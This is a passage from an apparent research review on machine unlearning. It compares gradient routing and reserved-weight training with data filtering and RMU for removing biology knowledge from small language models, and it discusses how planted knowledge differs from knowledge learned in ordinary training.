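This agrees with LACUNA and uses knowledge that the models acquired normally. But it brings back part of the circularity, because the answer key comes from vocabulary projection, which is a localization method, and from an ablation test of its results. The answer key can't include a store that writes no recognisable words, and A might be such a store if R alone could turn its signal into "Seattle". A change to the concept vectors is good evidence that unlearning has reached some of the stored knowledge, and if they are intact, that is good evidence that it has missed some.

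### Models that keep knowledge in one place

Planting also has a practical use: if developers decide during training where a model will store dangerous knowledge, they don't have to search for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, which uses masks on the gradients to control which data can change which part of the network. LACUNA's masking comes from this work.

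In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a sample of other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
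- The remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology, trained the whole model as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They then retrained the model on biology and counted the steps it took to match a model that had learned biology normally.

| How they removed biology | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
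| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Confining biology to reserved weights | 350 |

Removing the reserved weights was therefore about as lasting as never teaching the subject. Part of the model's resistance to retraining might come from it being slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of similar general ability, and by the later stages of retraining the two were relearning the subject at much the same rate. Even so, removing the weights resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and far better than RMU.

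Training on unlabelled text could have undermined the method by storing the same knowledge in the other weights. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one case, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7% (965,000 / 144 million). Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

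Shilov and colleagues think that the separation reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights handle Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story produces larger relative gradients there, so the new learning happens in those weights too. The gradient measurements support this for the reserved weights, but the other weights responded much more similarly to both languages. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

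The results show that removing knowledge from a known location can have a lasting effect if training put nearly all of that knowledge there. In the other tests on planted information, the rest of the model wasn't trained to work without the weights that held it. The method increased training compute by about 5%, and the models were thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Shilov and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text about biology, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task.

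### Planted and ordinary knowledge

How far these results apply to normal training depends on how closely planted knowledge resembles knowledge that a model acquires when every weight is free to change, and this varies a good deal between tests. Chang and colleagues trained a finished model on only one sentence until it could recite it. Lee and colleagues trained 10% of the vectors and froze everything else in the model. They chose 10% because training then worked about as well as with no restriction, but they admit that their findings may not carry over to models without such limits. LACUNA is closer to normal training because its personal data was mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text. Even so, its models memorised less than models trained without masks.

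Random planting may also be unfair to methods that rely on where models usually keep facts. AlphaEdit edits early-to-middle MLPs because causal tracing on ordinary facts singled out those layers. LACUNA's masks spread the planted data across nearly all layers, including attention weights, so a method that targets the right layers for ordinary facts could score badly. This objection is somewhat weaker because training determines how much each weight within a mask changes, and it could still have changed the usual layers most.

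Ordinary knowledge probably overlaps more in a model's weights than the profiles planted by Boglioni and colleagues. The addresses in GPT-2 XL seemed to share neurons, whereas Boglioni and colleagues deliberately put the profiles to forget and the profiles to keep in different weights. That should make knowing the location more useful than in an ordinary model, because an edit to exactly the right weights has less other information to damage. Lee and colleagues separated the two less fully. Their model learned the questions to keep with all its weights, including those that later held the questions to forget, so retraining the true region could still damage what the model was meant to keep. This may partly explain why retraining that region gave no better balance of forgetting and retention.

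Any location can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that the circuits behind a task move during further training, especially when the task depends on attention heads. Boglioni and colleagues guarded against this by planting information only in layers before the last two and restricting the later instruction training to those last two. Developers who locate a fact in an ordinary model and then train the model further don't have this protection.
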